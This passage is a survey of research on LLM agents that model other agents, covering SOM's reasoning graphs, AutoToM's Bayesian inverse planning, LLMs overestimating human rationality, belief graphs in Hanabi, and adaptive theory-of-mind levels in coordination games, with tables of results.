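A description of another agent's behavior such as "it always plays rock" leaves out how the agent gets from what it observes to what it does. Structured Opponent Modeling, which Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) present in *SOM*, represents this process as a graph. The graph starts with an arrow from each thing the agent can observe, such as the last round's average, to the opponent's action.

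After every round, the language model explains what the opponent just did. A second call turns the explanation into a chain with intermediate steps. In a guessing game, the chain might run from the last average, through "expects the others to go lower", to the opponent's guess. If a step means the same as one already in the graph, the existing step's count goes up by one. Otherwise it becomes a new step, and the system deletes the steps with the lowest counts.

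To predict the next action, the system works through the graph in order. At each step, it gives the language model the values of the preceding steps and examples of similar inferences from past rounds, and the model fills in the next value. If the final prediction is right, the system stores every inference that led to it as an example for that opponent, including any faulty inferences that led to the right answer by luck. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the graph's arrows are patterns inferred from observation, not verified causes of the opponent's behaviour.

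The main test was a version of Nagel's guessing game in which the target is 80 percent of the average. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and had five practice episodes before the test. The next table gives the results against an opponent that reasons step by step, as Cao and colleagues added one part at a time to the agent.

| Version | Prediction deviation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
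| Language model only | 43.0% | 0.04 |
| + arrows from observations to action | 30.4% | 0.19 |
| + intermediate steps | 27.1% | 0.51 |
| + deleting weak steps | 26.9% | 0.54 |
| + stored examples (full system) | 25.3% | 0.61 |

Most of the reduction in prediction error came with the first arrows, but most of the gain in wins came with the intermediate steps, which improved the predictions by only about three points. As in the merging and cooking experiments, reward did not rise in proportion to accuracy.

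The full system won 53 percent of games, averaged over seven kinds of opponent. Step-by-step reasoning alone won 35 percent, and a method that prompts the model to reason about others in nested levels won 45 percent. The nested method also predicts the other players, so both it and the full system use explicit models of others. The less structured of the two did slightly better against the simplest opponent. In an auction game where players bid for water to stay alive, the full system lasted 7.8 rounds on average and the nested method 7.1. Against opponents that used the full system, the full system lasted only 4.9 rounds, while the nested method lasted 6.1.

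Because the graph and examples are text, another language model can use them. When Llama 3 8B reasoned step by step, it won 7 percent of its games against the opponent that also reasoned step by step. It won 31 percent when it used the graph and examples that GPT-4o had built while playing the same opponent. A designer could not transfer a trained network's memory to a different network as easily.

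### Leaving the inference to Bayes' rule

In both of these designs, the language model draws the conclusions, but *AutoToM* uses it only for judgements that are hard to program and leaves the rest to a separate Bayesian procedure. The language model first extracts what a person did and said from a story, then proposes the smallest set of hidden variables needed to answer the question, which may be just a goal. It suggests a few possible values for each variable and estimates the conditional probabilities, such as how likely someone is to open a cupboard if they want a snack and believe there is one inside. The Bayesian procedure then combines these probabilities by inverse planning, as in the food-truck example.

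If the answer is too uncertain, the system tries adding a variable, such as a belief, or including an earlier moment of the story. It scores each version by the certainty of its answer, measured as negative entropy, minus a penalty for each hidden variable. Suppose a model with only a goal gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and adding a belief changes these to 0.95 and 0.05. The entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.20, so adding the belief raises the score if the penalty per variable is less than 0.47. Because the score depends on certainty rather than accuracy, a version that gives a wrong answer can still score well.

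Across five sets of questions about people's minds, GPT-4o alone answered 63 percent correctly, and *AutoToM* with GPT-4o answered 81 percent correctly. Models that the researchers specified by hand reached 83 percent. *AutoToM*'s gain over GPT-4o was 31 points on a set with very long descriptions of people's behaviour, but under 5 points on a set of short everyday stories, where GPT-4o alone was already right 82 percent of the time. Including every moment of a story lowered accuracy, apparently because irrelevant details distracted the model.

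In the 2025 conference version of *AutoToM*, the method also beat large reasoning models and guided an agent's decisions during a task. But the five sets of questions test literal theory of mind, so the 81 percent score is weak evidence of how well an agent would act on the answers.

### People who always maximise

The procedure's accuracy depends on the probabilities it receives, which reflect the language model's assumptions about how people choose. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested those assumptions on 9,831 choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. They tested general-purpose models, whereas Centaur is not one.

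When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o reason step by step about what a person would pick, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the option with the higher expected value. People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule, so the predictions overstated how rational people are. The correlation was lowest for the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, at 0.57, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 0.76, Llama 3 70B at 0.80 and GPT-4 Turbo at 0.93. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were less rational but mostly no more accurate, and sometimes ignored the probabilities. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were closer to what people had chosen.

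People make a similar mistake about each other. In a second task, GPT-4o inferred what someone wanted from what they chose, and its inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human observers. An assistant with this bias would therefore seem to understand people well, but would be as overconfident about their goals as the robot that overestimates β.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the gambling experiment with the models of 2026. The nearest evidence mostly concerns what newer models choose for themselves. This is somewhat relevant because GPT-4o gave similar answers whether it was predicting a person's choice or choosing as a person would. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models that reason before answering are consistently more rational than those that don't. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about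 preferences, but often rational ones in tasks about beliefs. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), most models had attitudes to risk comparable to people's.

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) comes closer, because its language models took the place of human participants in experiments on ordering stock and forecasting demand. The models were biased in the same direction as people but were more rational on average. The old result may well still hold for tasks with a calculable right answer, but a designer would have to test the particular model.

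### Switching the explicit model off

The cooperative card game Hanabi is well suited to testing whether an explicit model of other agents helps. Players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints, so they have to work out what a partner meant by each hint. In *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph*, Sun, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave language models a "belief graph" that records what each player knows and what each thinks the others know.

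The graph made no difference in five of six test positions, because the models already chose the right action. The sixth was a trap in which the partner has hinted at a card that the player must not play yet. To realize that the card must wait, the player has to consider what the partner thinks the player knows. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a weak model, chose correctly 80 percent of the time with the graph in its prompt, 10 percent without it and 4 percent with a false graph. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, chose correctly about 20 percent of the time in all three cases.

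Gemini 2.5 Flash was right every time when a planner used the graph to rank the possible actions and the model had to pick from the top three. The rock-paper-scissors results suggest this remedy, since the forecast now goes to a planner that computes with it. But an optional list could be worse than no list. Llama 3.1 70B was right in all 20 trials without a list and in all 20 when it had to choose from one, but in only two when it could see the list and ignore it.

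The benefits over whole games were small. With the graph, Llama's average score rose from 3.4 to 4.5 out of 25. With only ten games per condition, that difference could be chance, although the games also lasted 61 percent longer. Agreeing in advance on what hints mean seemed to help more, with an average of 6.4 in five games, compared with 2.8 for the baseline. A related version that also tracked the partner's knowledge averaged only 3.9. With five players, graphs with deeper nesting lowered the score by 1.5 points. Specialised Hanabi programs score close to 25.

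### One level too many

Extra nesting can also hurt when every step of the reasoning is correct. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had two agents built on Llama 3.3 70B choose A or B for 15 rounds. The agents started with the same choice, and each earned 5 points whenever their choices differed, for a maximum of 75.

Suppose both agents have just chosen A. A level-0 agent assumes nothing about its partner's next move and switches to B. A level-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A. A level-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches, as a level-0 agent does. The two agents succeed only if one switches and the other stays. The table shows the scores of pairs that saw only the previous round, and how many steps similar pairs needed to deliver a soup in Overcooked, where the limit was 100 steps.

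| Levels | Points | Steps in Overcooked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 96 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 84 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 95–99 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 44 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 49–51 |

A level-1 agent works perfectly with a level-0 partner but very badly with another level-1 agent. Raising it to level 2 makes the first partnership fail and the second succeed. Mu and colleagues therefore built an agent that estimates its partner's level. It predicts what a partner at each of the three levels would do, tracks which predictions are correct, and responds to the level that has predicted best. With partners of fixed level, it scored between 70 and 75.

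Two copies of this agent scored 0, because each kept adjusting to the other in the same way at the same time. A second version chooses a level at random, with a probability that shrinks by a factor of e for every wrong prediction. Two copies of that version averaged 68, because their random choices eventually differed.

Depth mattered less when coordination was easier. With three options instead of two, and more randomness in the language model's answers, mismatched pairs scored between 41 and 66 when they saw only the previous round. In Overcooked with a mix of partners, the two adaptive versions needed 48 and 49 steps on average, while agents with a fixed level needed between 56 and 65. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent, trained in a population of partners without an explicit model of them, also needed 49.
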